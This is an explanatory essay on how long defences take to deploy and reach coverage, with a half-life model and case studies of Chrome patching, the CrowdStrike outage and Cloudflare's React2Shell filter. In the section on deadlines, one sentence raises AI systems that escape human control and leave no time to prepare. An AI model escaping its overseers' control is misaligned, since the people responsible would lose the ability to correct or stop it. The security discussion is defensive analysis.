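# Which Defensive Measures Can Be Deployed in Weeks and Which Take Years

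## How to measure the speed of a defence

Defences against new dangers take very different amounts of time to put in place. A company that makes a web browser can send a security fix to a large share of its users within days, while an electricity company needs years to build a new power line. The difference usually does little harm, because most dangers grow slowly enough for the slow measures to catch up. But when the warning comes late, people need to know which defences they can still put in place and which they should have begun long before anyone saw the danger coming.

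This kind of work is called hardening, which means making systems or institutions harder to attack, or quicker to recover, before an attack comes. Its speed has come to matter more as artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced, because AI may produce new means of attack faster than societies have ever had to respond to them.

### Why a fast takeoff sets a deadline

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it in weeks or months, or at most about a year. People expect this to happen through a loop in which AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers help build better systems, which do that work better still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term well known, used a narrower definition. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) summarises his view that a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a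 moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The wider definition is more useful for judging defences, because almost nothing helps within minutes or days except what is already running. Deployment speed matters only if there are weeks or months to use. Critics have doubted from the start that a fast takeoff is likely, as *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) recorded, but a planner needs to grant only that one is possible.

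MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain the deadline with a thought experiment that compresses the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The bomb then falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Only the dates would change if everything sped up equally, but human thought, learning and negotiation keep their old pace, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. Relative to the technology, they slow down as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A defence that takes nine months to deploy would still take nine months, and in that time the technology it guards against, moving at ten times the usual pace, would advance by seven and a half years.

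They also give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The vaccine already existed, but almost a month passed between the announcement of its final-stage trial results and the key US meeting on its emergency authorisation. They suggest that one possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

### Three times and their sum

That month does not show up in an account of how quickly scientists produced a vaccine, so a single figure for the speed of a defence can mislead. It helps to measure three spans separately:

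- *Time to availability* runs from the decision to act, or the discovery of a weakness, until a working defence exists.
- *Time to deployment* runs from that moment until the first real users or sites have it.
- *Time to coverage* runs from first deployment until a stated share of those who need the defence have it working.

Suppose a thief steals the caretaker's master key to a block of 200 flats. A locksmith has a new lock ready in two days. The landlord approves the price, and the first door gets its lock three days later. After that, the fitter needs tenants to be at home, and each week replaces half of the remaining old locks. The landlord can truthfully say that a solution took two days, but the tenant in the middle of the queue waited twelve days, and it took more than seven weeks to get down to the last two old locks.

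Software behaves in much the same way. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race between people who write and install patches (changes to a program that remove a flaw) and people who write exploits (tools that use the flaw to break in). In the data they drew on, 78% of patches existed before the flaw became public. For the remainder, the curve they fitted implies that half were ready within about ten days. Installation was far slower: a typical flaw needed about 100 days before half of the affected machines had the patch. With exploits appearing at the pace of those years, the share of machines that an attacker could break into peaked at 41% after 55 days and still stood at 8.5% after a year. (This is for flaws that became public before a patch existed.)

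In their model, removing all delay in writing patches would barely change that exposure, while cutting the delay in installing them to a fifth would reduce it considerably. The numbers come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, and AI systems have since become much better at writing exploits. If anything, this strengthens the case for faster installation, because in the variant of the model with instant exploits, every unpatched machine is open to attack from the first day.

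The arithmetic of the three spans is short:

total time = time to availability + time to deployment + time to coverage

latest start date = deadline − total time

Anyone who begins after the latest start date finishes too late. The spans follow one another by definition, so adding them counts no time twice, but the work behind them can overlap. A landlord who orders 200 locks while the locksmith is still testing the first one shortens the later spans and therefore the total. Lohn and Jackson point out that even if each delay is often short, a very short total is rare, because at least one of the delays is likely to be sizeable.

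### How coverage grows

Where many separate owners have to adopt a defence, some act at once, most follow over the next weeks, and a few are very late. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that in every period of *h* days, half of the machines that still lack the fix receive it. After *h* days half are covered, after 2*h* three quarters, after 3*h* seven eighths. In general the covered share after *t* days is

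covered share = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

Lohn and Jackson write the same curve as 1 − e^(−βt), where β is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *h*. Several earlier studies had found this shape in real patching data. Coverage reaches 99% when 2^(−t/h) = 0.01, so *t* = *h* × log₂ 100, or about 6.6*h*.

| Covered share | Days, as a multiple of *h* | *h* = 3 days | *h* = 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3 | 40 |
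| 90% | 3.3 | 10 | 133 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 20 | 266 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 30 | 399 |

Going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from zero to 90%. A half-life of 40 days is plausible, since *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a 2015 study in which the median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days after disclosure, even with automatic updating. The median share of computers patched by the time exploits were available was at most 14%.

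Suppose a danger will arrive in 180 days, and a fix takes 10 days to write and another 5 to reach its first users. With *h* = 3, the curve gives a total time to 99% coverage of 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 days, so the defenders can start as late as day 145. With *h* = 40, the total is 10 + 5 + 266 = 281 days, so they needed to start 101 days ago. An AI system that writes the fix instantly would save 10 days, and they would still be 91 days late.

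MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can wait for very capable AI to solve them. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching by hand for drug candidates today gains little. They don't think this applies where the delay lies with people, as in negotiating a treaty, building an institution or training staff. In a related dispute about the economy at large, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "slow diffusion" position, on which regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure hold up the adoption of AI however capable it becomes. People usually offer this as a reason for calm, but the same obstacles also slow the adoption of defences, while criminals can use AI without seeking approval.

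The curve has one feature that real cases often lack, which is that it eventually gets as close to 100% as one likes. Some owners never update. The device may be forgotten in a cupboard, its maker may have gone out of business, or the owner may not dare to touch a system that runs a factory. If a share *u* of machines never gets the fix and the others follow the curve, then

covered share = (1 − u) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

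With *u* = 5%, coverage never rises above 95%. Even the quick defence with *h* = 3 reaches 94% after 20 days and barely rises afterwards. The stragglers also delay targets below 95%. At *h* = 40, reaching 90% takes 170 days instead of 133. Reaching 99% requires another measure, such as disconnecting the old machines or blocking the attack before it reaches them.

The group that never updates can be very large. Maven is a system through which Java programmers share libraries of code, many of which depend on one another. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) reports that only 196 vulnerabilities, about 9% of those studied, were eventually fixed in the latest version of every dependent library. This figure doesn't carry over directly to people's computers, but it shows how far updates can fall short of full coverage when each volunteer in a chain waits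 for the one before.

Where one factory or one crew is the bottleneck, coverage grows by a roughly fixed number of sites a month instead of following a half-life, and the last one percent may take no longer than the first. For both kinds of rollout, a time to coverage is meaningful only if someone has specified what share counts as covered.

### How much coverage is enough

That share depends on the threat. An intruder trying to enter a company's network may need only one weak machine. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 99% of machines patched, an attacker who tries 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of getting in. With 99.9% patched, the chance is still about 10%.

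Lohn and Jackson apply this formula to phishing, the sending of fake messages that trick people into giving an attacker access. The share of people who click on such messages has fallen from about 25% to about 3%, but an attacker can make up for this by sending more of them. A 95% chance of at least one click took 11 messages at the old rate and takes 99 at the new one, and the extra 88 emails cost almost nothing. Training still helps because each extra message is another chance for someone to raise the alarm. In their baseline model, the attacker does best with 26 messages and has a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. Partial protection is therefore more useful to a defender who has a working alarm.

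A defence against an infectious disease can work without reaching everyone. Suppose each patient would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, and a vaccine fully blocks transmission. If a share *p* of people are vaccinated, each patient infects *R* × (1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which happens when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. For *R* = 2, the threshold is half the population. For measles, where *R* is 12 or more, it is above 90%.

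A rollout with *h* = 40 protects half the population in 40 days, but takes 266 days to reach the 99% coverage that a network might need. If a takeoff lasts a few months, the same rollout could therefore provide enough protection against one threat well before the takeoff ends, but too late against another.

### Where the deadline comes from

Calculating the latest start date for a defence requires a deadline, and nobody knows when a takeoff will happen. For the misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes measuring the adaptation buffer instead, which is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. The first AI system to reach such a capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Toner writes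 that a high-end gaming chip can often handle a task only a couple of years after it needed a world-class computing cluster. During the buffer, defenders know what is coming. Work on a defence can wait for the demonstration if its total time is shorter than the buffer, but otherwise it has to start earlier.

Toner sees two ways to gain time for defensive work. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability by months or years, or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly so that the work can start earlier. Trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons are one way to improve these forecasts. When she wrote, she thought the forecast was already clear for models that help novices create known pathogens, and that preparations should therefore begin.

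She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive together in less than a few years, and she does not extend the argument to AI systems that themselves escape human control. A danger from the most advanced system itself can arise before the capability spreads, so there may be no buffer to use.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers what defenders can do once a capability has spread. It divides the path to harm into three stages, the use of an AI system, the initial harm and the wider impact, and matches a type of measure to each. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write phishing messages and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find (avoidance), train them and let only a few people open sensitive files (defence), and keep some misleading documents on its servers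 so that buyers cannot rely on the stolen material (remedy).

A single threat therefore has more than one deadline. Avoidance has to be in place before attackers start, and defence before an attempt succeeds. A remedy works after the damage has begun, as when a hospital switches to backup power or a city restarts its grid from a rehearsed plan. That allows some extra time, but the hospital has to buy the generators and the city has to run the drills beforehand, so there is also a latest date to start preparing a remedy. A good remedy may also lower the coverage that the defence needs, since a society can tolerate more break-ins if each does little damage.

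Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying the risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it works. When there is no discovered flaw to measure from, time to availability is counted only from a decision, so it leaves out the earlier steps, which can take longer than all the later ones. Their example is smoking, where society took decades to act after the harms were widely understood.

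It is also hard to check whether a defence has been adopted and whether it works. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, separate a country's coping capacity, which is what it has in place to respond to a shock, from its slower adaptive capacity, and propose the rate of patch adoption as one indicator of coping. When they tried their method on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found little concrete evidence that most measures of this kind work against AI-related harms, so a society could reach 99% coverage with something that fails. They call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench a useless measure and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. If the deadline is half a year away, a defence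 that takes 35 days in total leaves time to run a trial first. One that takes 281 days does not, so the people who decide have to accept some risk of building the wrong thing.

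## Software updates pushed by the vendor: Chrome and CrowdStrike

Browser makers can come close to the three-day half-life in the quick example above, even when a defence has to reach a billion people or more. They use a central push, in which one organisation sends a change to many machines without their owners having to act. Fixes spread much more slowly when owners must install each one themselves. Google's Chrome browser is a well-documented example of a central push. The security company CrowdStrike used the same method in July 2024 to send out a faulty file, which crashed millions of computers in little more than an hour.

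### One fix from report to restart

On 11 February 2026 the security researcher Shaheen Fazim told Google about a flaw in Chrome's handling of CSS, the language that sets the fonts and layout of web pages. Security Affairs reported in *Google fixes first actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (2026) that it was a use-after-free bug, meaning Chrome kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who lured someone to a specially built page could run code inside Chrome's sandbox, the walled-off area where the browser handles web content. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw before a fix existed, which made it a zero-day. Google published its fix on 13 February, according to Expert Insights' *Google Patches Chrome Zero-Day With CVSS 8.8 Rating* (2026).

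Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the life of such a bug into five steps. Someone finds it, the security team triages it (checks that it is real, rates it and gives it to the right developer), a developer fixes it, Google releases a new version, and the user restarts the browser, which applies the update.

Finding a flaw can take any length of time. In early 2026 one of Google's AI systems found a flaw that had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. It would have let an attacker who had already taken over part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Triage used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour per report. That is manageable for one bug, but by March 2026 Google had received more reports than in all of 2025. An automated system now does much of the triage by discarding spam and duplicates, reproducing the bug and rating its severity.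 To fix the bug, one set of AI agents writes several candidate fixes, another picks the best, and others write the tests, before a developer reviews the result. Google estimates that the test-writing agents alone can save weeks of a developer's time.

Google estimates that triage, fixing, testing and release together take one to two days, and the February flaw fits that estimate. Its fix also beat the seven-day target for flaws under active attack that members of the Chrome team gave O'Neill in *How Chrome prepares updates for billions of users*. But Google also publishes the date it learned of each flaw, and most fixes took much longer to release. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) of 27 October lists four flaws with the top rating, "critical", all reported between 10 and 20 days earlier. The six critical flaws in Google's notes of 17 November had been reported between 22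 and 63 days earlier, and the only one in the notes of 23 November had been reported 87 days earlier.

| Part of Chrome with the flaw | Reported (2026) | Fix released (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS fonts (already under attack) | 11 February | 13 February | 2 |
| Layout | 17 October | 27 October | 10 |
| WebAudio | 26 October | 17 November | 22 |
| WebView | 15 September | 17 November | 63 |
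| Variations | 28 August | 23 November | 87 |

So the one to two days probably describe how fast Google can fix an urgent flaw, and the usual wait is a matter of weeks. The longer wait is less worrying because Google found some of these flaws itself, and a flaw does no harm while no attacker knows about it. Still, even for critical flaws, the time from discovery to an available Chrome fix ranges from two days to about three months. Someone planning for a sudden wave of attacks can count on a two-day fix only for flaws that Google treats as emergencies.

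### The patch gap

Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project whose code anyone can read. When a developer adds a security fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong, and attack people who do not have the fix yet. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and users installing it. Google keeps the bug reports private until most users have updated, but it can't hide the changed code.

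A fix added to Chrome's main code typically takes weeks to reach Stable, the version that nearly everyone runs. Google copies fixes for severe bugs into the current Stable version, and the rest wait for the next major version, or milestone. Google released a new milestone every four weeks from 2021 and added weekly security updates in between from 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). On 8 September 2026, with Chrome 153, it moved to a new milestone every two weeks.

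According to the timetables in that announcement, the team copied the main code for final testing 29 days before the release under the old schedule, and does so 22 days before under the new one. A fix that just makes the copy therefore used to wait 29 days and now waits 22. One that just misses it must wait for the next copy, for a total of 57 days before and 36 now. By a rough calculation, the average wait falls from about 43 days to 29. Doubling the pace of releases shortens the wait by only a third, because three weeks of testing remain in either case.

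Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150 together, more than in the previous 23 milestones combined. The counts have since fallen but remain high. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* that Chrome 153 came with 230 fixes, one of them for a flaw already under attack. An update on 1 December carried 229, 21 of them for critical flaws, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 in *「Google Chrome 158」で“致命的”なもの21件を含む229件の脆弱性修正* (2026). Each fix closes a way in for attackers, but it also gives them a public hint for as long as the patch gap lasts, and the AI models that help Google find flaws can help attackers interpret the fixes. Google therefore has a strong reason to release fixes quickly. In July 2026 it announced a pilot of two security releases a week, citing "fast-moving, AI-powered attacks."

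If fixes become ready at random moments, a second weekly release cuts the average wait from three and a half days to a day and three quarters. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted in August that Google had not said whether the pilot would become permanent. The release dates since then don't suggest that it has, at least on desktop computers. Google's public log, *Chrome Releases*, lists desktop Stable updates on 3, 11, 17 and 23 November and 1 December, six to eight days apart. Android phones did get two updates in the first week of November.

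The patch gap also affects other browsers built on Chromium, and it is often longer for them. Microsoft Edge and Brave share most of Chromium's flaws because they use its code, and heise online's *Chrome* advises their users to check for separate updates, which usually come a little later. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, packages Chromium for its users itself. According to Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-2441 chromium* (2026), Fedora's maintainers opened an entry for the February flaw on the day Google released the fix and closed it with an update ten days later. Attackers were using the flaw throughout those ten days.

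### Waiting for the restart

Since 2008 Chrome has downloaded updates in the background without asking, but a new version takes effect only when the browser restarts. Google's own work takes one to two days, and the company concedes that waiting for the user to restart can add a lot to the risk by comparison. People have good reasons to put off restarting, such as having many tabs open or being halfway through a form.

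Google gives no current figure for how long Chrome users wait to update. The clearest measurement comes from 2009, when Stefan Frei of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology and Thomas Duebendorfer of Google studied Google's logs, which record each visitor's browser version. Internet News' *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (2009) reported that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within 21 days of its release, against 85% of Firefox users. If coverage followed the half-life curve, Chrome's half-life was about four days and Firefox's nearly eight. Each half-life is calculated from a single data point, so these figures cannot show whether coverage follows that curve. The data is also old, and the true figure today could be worse because many people now close their laptops instead of shutting them down and may keep the same browser session running for weeks.

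With that caution, time to availability for the February flaw was two days. Time to deployment was close to zero, because the first users get a new version on the day Google releases it. Time to coverage was about three weeks for 97% of users, if the 2009 figure still holds, and makes up nearly all of the 23-day total. Halving the half-life from four days to two would bring 97% coverage about ten days sooner, while a second weekly release would save less than two days. Lohn and Jackson reached a similar conclusion with their model of patching.

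Google is therefore trying to remove the need for a restart. Chrome runs as many separate processes, for example one for drawing graphics and several for displaying pages. Google's main project, dynamic patching, would replace these background processes one by one with updated versions while the browser stays open, so that most updates would need no full restart. Google is still researching the idea and has not announced a date. A smaller change, already in use, applies to Macs, where Chrome often keeps running after the user has closed every window. Since Chrome 150, it restarts itself in that state if an update is waiting.

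Companies control their employees' machines, so administrators can set Chrome to remind people to restart and eventually force them to. Some companies prefer to update more slowly because an update can break a program they depend on. They can choose Extended Stable, which gets a new milestone only every eight weeks but still gets security fixes in between, including 151 in early December. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, call the two-week version the most secure choice and recommend it for most company users.

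### Why Google holds some users back

Even a user who restarts daily may not get a fix on the day of release, because Google sends most updates out as a staged rollout, to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing breaks. Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, a document from the time when a new version came out every six weeks, gives the steps. On Windows and Mac the share goes from 5% to 15%, then 50%, then everyone. Linux users all get the update at once. On iPhones the schedule is fixed and lasts a week:

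| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of iPhones offered the update | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

On this schedule, the average iPhone user gets the update about five days later than if Google offered it to everyone on the first day. The desktop percentages may have changed since, but Google still writes in its release notes that each update will roll out over the coming days or weeks.

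gHacks' *Why is Google rolling out Chrome updates over time?* complained that gradual rollouts delay security fixes for some users. Google is deliberately leaving those users without a fix that is public and that attackers can study. Chrome team members explained to O'Neill that a gradual rollout lets Google halt the update when a serious bug turns up, repair the new version and start again, so most users never see the problem.

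### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on each of the customer's computers and watches for signs of an attack. On Windows, the sensor works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious programs from early in startup. A crash there takes the whole computer down, so CrowdStrike tests each new version of the sensor at length and has Microsoft certify it.

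Attackers change their methods faster than that, so CrowdStrike also sends out channel files, which contain patterns for the sensor to look for. These files are configuration data and don't require a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them, number 291, crashed the machines.

In February 2024 the company had added a new kind of pattern to the sensor to detect attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs pass messages to one another. The definition of this kind of pattern had 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard in that field.

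On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which had a specific value to match in the 21st field. The program that checks channel files before release approved it, because that program was also written for 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor had a list of only 20 values, so it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 4:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 5:27, according to a company filing reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, which works out to about 109,000 a minute. The update needed no restart, because the sensor began using the new patterns the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. It is hard to think of a faster defence. If the file had been sound, CrowdStrike would have protected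 millions of machines against a new method of attack in little more than an hour.

Undoing the update was harder because many of the computers crashed, restarted and crashed again, so they could not simply go back to the earlier file. Technicians often had to repair them by hand. Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, wrote that his company's technicians had to fix more than 26,000 computers and devices one at a time, at its contact centres and 365 airports. If each repair took 15 minutes, that would be 6,500 hours of work, not counting travel.

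CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that the remedy was available after 78 minutes and that many systems were back within hours. Coverage took ten days, with about 99% as many Windows sensors online on 29 July as before the update. That percentage counts all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down that day may have been well above 1%. However, the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so some of the missing ones may have had nothing to do with the outage.

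### What a staged rollout costs and saves

CrowdStrike had not released these updates in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and noticed the crashes just as quickly, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The real number might have been a little higher, because a company may take longer to notice trouble when fewer customers call.

A simple model shows when this insurance is worth its price. Let *q* be the chance that an update crashes the machines that get it, *s* the share of machines in the first stage, *d* the average number of extra days that staging makes people wait, and *λ* the share of unprotected machines that attackers break into each day. Assume that the first stage always exposes a bad update, and that a crash and a break-in do equal damage. Staging is then worthwhile if

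*q* × (1 − *s*) > *λ* × *d*

Suppose the first stage covers 1% of machines, the average extra wait is six hours, and attackers break into one unprotected machine in a thousand each day. Staging is then worthwhile if more than about one update in 4,000 is bad. With the five-day delay of the iPhone schedule, it is worthwhile only if more than about one in 200 is bad. If attackers were a hundred times faster, breaking into one unprotected machine in ten each day, even the six-hour delay would be worthwhile only if more than about one update in 40 were bad, and few vendors ship bad updates that often. Faster attacks therefore give vendors more reason to update every machine at once.

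The assumption of equal damage understates the case for staging, though, because simultaneous failures are harder to fix. A company can handle an occasional break-in, but when 26,000 machines fail in the same hour, there are not enough technicians, and the backup computers may have failed too. A vendor in a hurry can also make this mistake more than once. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caused an outage in December 2025 with a change that it sent to its whole network within seconds. A compromise is to shorten the stages, for example by sending a change to 1% of machines half an hour before everyone else. This works for faults that appear at once, as CrowdStrike's did, but would miss a fault that takes a day to appear.

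CrowdStrike has since begun releasing new patterns in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to successively wider groups. It pauses after each stage to collect data and rolls a pattern back if problems appear. As part of fixing the fault itself, its engineers wrote a check on the number of input fields on 19 July, the day of the outage, and put it into use on 27 July. On 25 July they added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and they planned to deliver it to all affected sensor versions by 9 August. The automated tests now try a specific value in every field, and the company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

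Customers can now choose where and when they receive new patterns. Waiting protects a hospital or an airline from a bad file, provided that other customers receive the file first and report the crash. But the vendor no longer fully controls the rollout, because these customers get new protection only when their own administrators allow it.

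## Filtering attacks in the cloud: the React2Shell flaw

Chrome's updates still have to reach every computer and wait for a restart. A cloud provider can avoid both delays by applying a control on its own servers. In December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare used such a control to shield websites from a severe flaw, now known as React2Shell, nearly a day before the flaw became public. Three days later, while widening that protection, its engineers accidentally broke sites that carried more than a quarter of the company's web traffic.

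### How one rule protects many sites

A web application firewall filters the traffic between a website and its visitors. Owners who use Cloudflare's firewall send their visitors' traffic through Cloudflare's network before it reaches their own server. When someone asks for a page or submits a form, a Cloudflare machine holds the request in memory, checks it against a list of rules and passes it on only if no rule blocks it. Each rule consists of a filter that selects certain requests and an action to apply to them, such as blocking or logging (Cloudflare, 2025).

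Cloudflare writes some of these rules itself and shares them with its customers. When a researcher finds a flaw in software that thousands of sites use, Cloudflare's engineers can write one rule that recognises attempts to exploit it. The rule then protects every site that has the shared rules switched on, even if the site's owner has never heard of the flaw. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new security rule reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

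In the block of flats with the stolen master key, the landlord could do something similar the same evening by telling a porter at the street door to turn strangers away. The tenants still need new locks, since someone may talk their way past the porter or climb in at the back.

### From report to attack

React is free software for building web pages, created at Meta. A newer feature, React Server Components, lets part of a page's code run on the website's server instead of in the visitor's browser. Many sites get it through Next.js, a set of tools maintained by the company Vercel. The flaw was in how the server decoded messages from browsers. An attacker could make the server run their code by sending a single specially built message, without logging in. The flaw's severity rating was 10.0, the highest possible.

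The security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November. According to React (2025), Meta's staff confirmed it on 30 November and a fix existed on 1 December. The React team then held the fix back for two days while hosting providers and the makers of affected software tested it and prepared their own protections. Cloudflare's rule went live at 17:00 GMT on 2 December. The React team published the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December.

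Attackers had no public code to study during those two days, so the patch gap had not yet begun. The firewall rule also revealed little, since its public description did not name React until the day of the announcement, according to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) saw no attempts to exploit the flaw before then.

This head start took a lot of informal work. In CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, said he had relied on personal contacts with security leaders at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere, and that his team had worked around the clock for at least two weeks. He wants the industry to find a more sustainable way to respond. The same few people could hardly keep this up if flaws this serious became common.

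It also depended on Davidson finding the flaw before attackers did, because nobody can write a rule for an attack that nobody has noticed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers were already exploiting a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, four days before its patches came out.

Attacks exploiting React2Shell began within hours of the flaw's announcement. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes early attempts against government sites, universities and operators of critical infrastructure, from IP addresses previously used by hacking groups linked to Asia. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attributed such attempts to groups linked to China.

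Less selective attackers took a little longer. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dates the first genuine public exploit to about 30 hours after the announcement. By the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time, Rapid7 had confirmed that a public exploit worked (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). About three hours later, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) detected their first attack, as reported in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*. They monitor 635 unused internet addresses in two blocks. These addresses host no websites, so anyone who attacks them is sweeping the internet without a particular target. The owner of an obscure site therefore had perhaps a day and a half to install the patch, though monitoring more addresses might have detected a sweep sooner.

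### Hundreds of millions of attempts

Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 December and the afternoon of 11 December, with 12.7 million in the busiest hour. The total for the first 11 days was more than a billion, according to the company's podcast, This Week in NET. Attempts at the unused addresses peaked on 19 December, more than two weeks after the patch. In early January the security company GreyNoise was still recording 300,000 to 400,000 attempts a day on its own sensors, according to CyberScoop.

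These totals overstate the number of attacks. The programs that triggered Cloudflare's rules most often included scanners from Assetnote, a security company, and others that appear to belong to companies' own security teams. Many of the requests probably went to sites that do not use React.

Confirmed victims are a better guide to the damage, though they understate it. The security company Palo Alto Networks knew of more than 60 affected organisations by mid-December. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, describes a single victim that several attackers broke into within a short time, with a defaced website among the results.

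### How many servers stayed exposed

The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for weak servers, found 77,664 vulnerable addresses in the first days (Verma, 2025, *Critical Web Vulnerability 'React2Shell' Now Actively Exploited, 77,000+ Servers Still Exposed*). On 8 December it counted more than 165,000, which hosted over 644,000 domains. Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* attributes the increase to major improvements in Shadowserver's scan. By 31 December the count had fallen to about 90,300, three quarters of them in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *RondoDox Botnet* (2026).

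If the scan stayed the same after 8 December, the number of exposed addresses fell by 45% in 23 days, a half-life of about 26 days. At that pace, 99% of the addresses counted on 8 December would not have been safe until the start of June 2026. Two counts are too few to show whether the pace was steady, and early patching was probably faster. In a report on the week to 11 December, DigiCert (2025) wrote that about half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, so the other half had been patched in little more than a week. The counts may also be somewhat too high, because scanners flagged some servers that their hosting providers were protecting, as Davidson noted.

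Some owners had still not installed the patch a year later. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes a campaign that used the flaw to steal more than 50,000 passwords and access keys from over 19,000 victims. The victims belonged to more than 400 organisations, according to *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) reports that the attacker used AI assistance and watched public records for newly launched sites, so a new server could come under attack within minutes of going live. The attacker also left a key on servers that still worked after the owner patched, so an owner who patches late may still have an intruder.

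### Whom the filter covered

| | Cloudflare's filter | React's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Time to availability | 3 days | 2 days |
| Time to deployment | seconds | 2 days, held back on purpose |
| Time to coverage | seconds for 90% of Cloudflare's servers | about a week for half of the exposed servers, perhaps six months for 99% |
| Who is left out | sites that do not use the filter, or have it switched off | owners who never update |

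The two coverage figures have different denominators. The filter immediately covered nearly all of Cloudflare's own network but none of the servers outside it. Even for customers, it checks only traffic that passes through Cloudflare, so an attacker who can reach a server at its own address avoids the filter. The sweeps that Singh and colleagues recorded worked this way, moving from one numerical address to the next.

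Not all customers of such providers were covered either. Cloudflare's free customers had the new rule by default, but those on paid plans had to make sure that its managed rules were switched on. Fastly, a competitor, offered what it called a virtual patch, which customers had to apply themselves. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also had to add the firewall rules themselves. For these customers, protection was delayed until each one acted, although the provider could have switched it on in seconds.

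### Why a filter only buys time

A filter recognises an attack by its form, so it stops the forms that its developers know or can foresee, and attackers can look for others. Vercel, which runs a firewall for the sites it hosts, offered $50,000 for each verified way around it. More than 116 researchers took part and found 20, and Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) says that it updated its filter 20 times within 48 hours as the reports came in. Cloudflare also had to improve its rule, and its *WAF Release* (2025) lists a better version a week after the announcement. Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) reports that GreyNoise had seen more than 70,000 different versions of the attack by early January and took this as a sign that attackers were trying to get past such filters.

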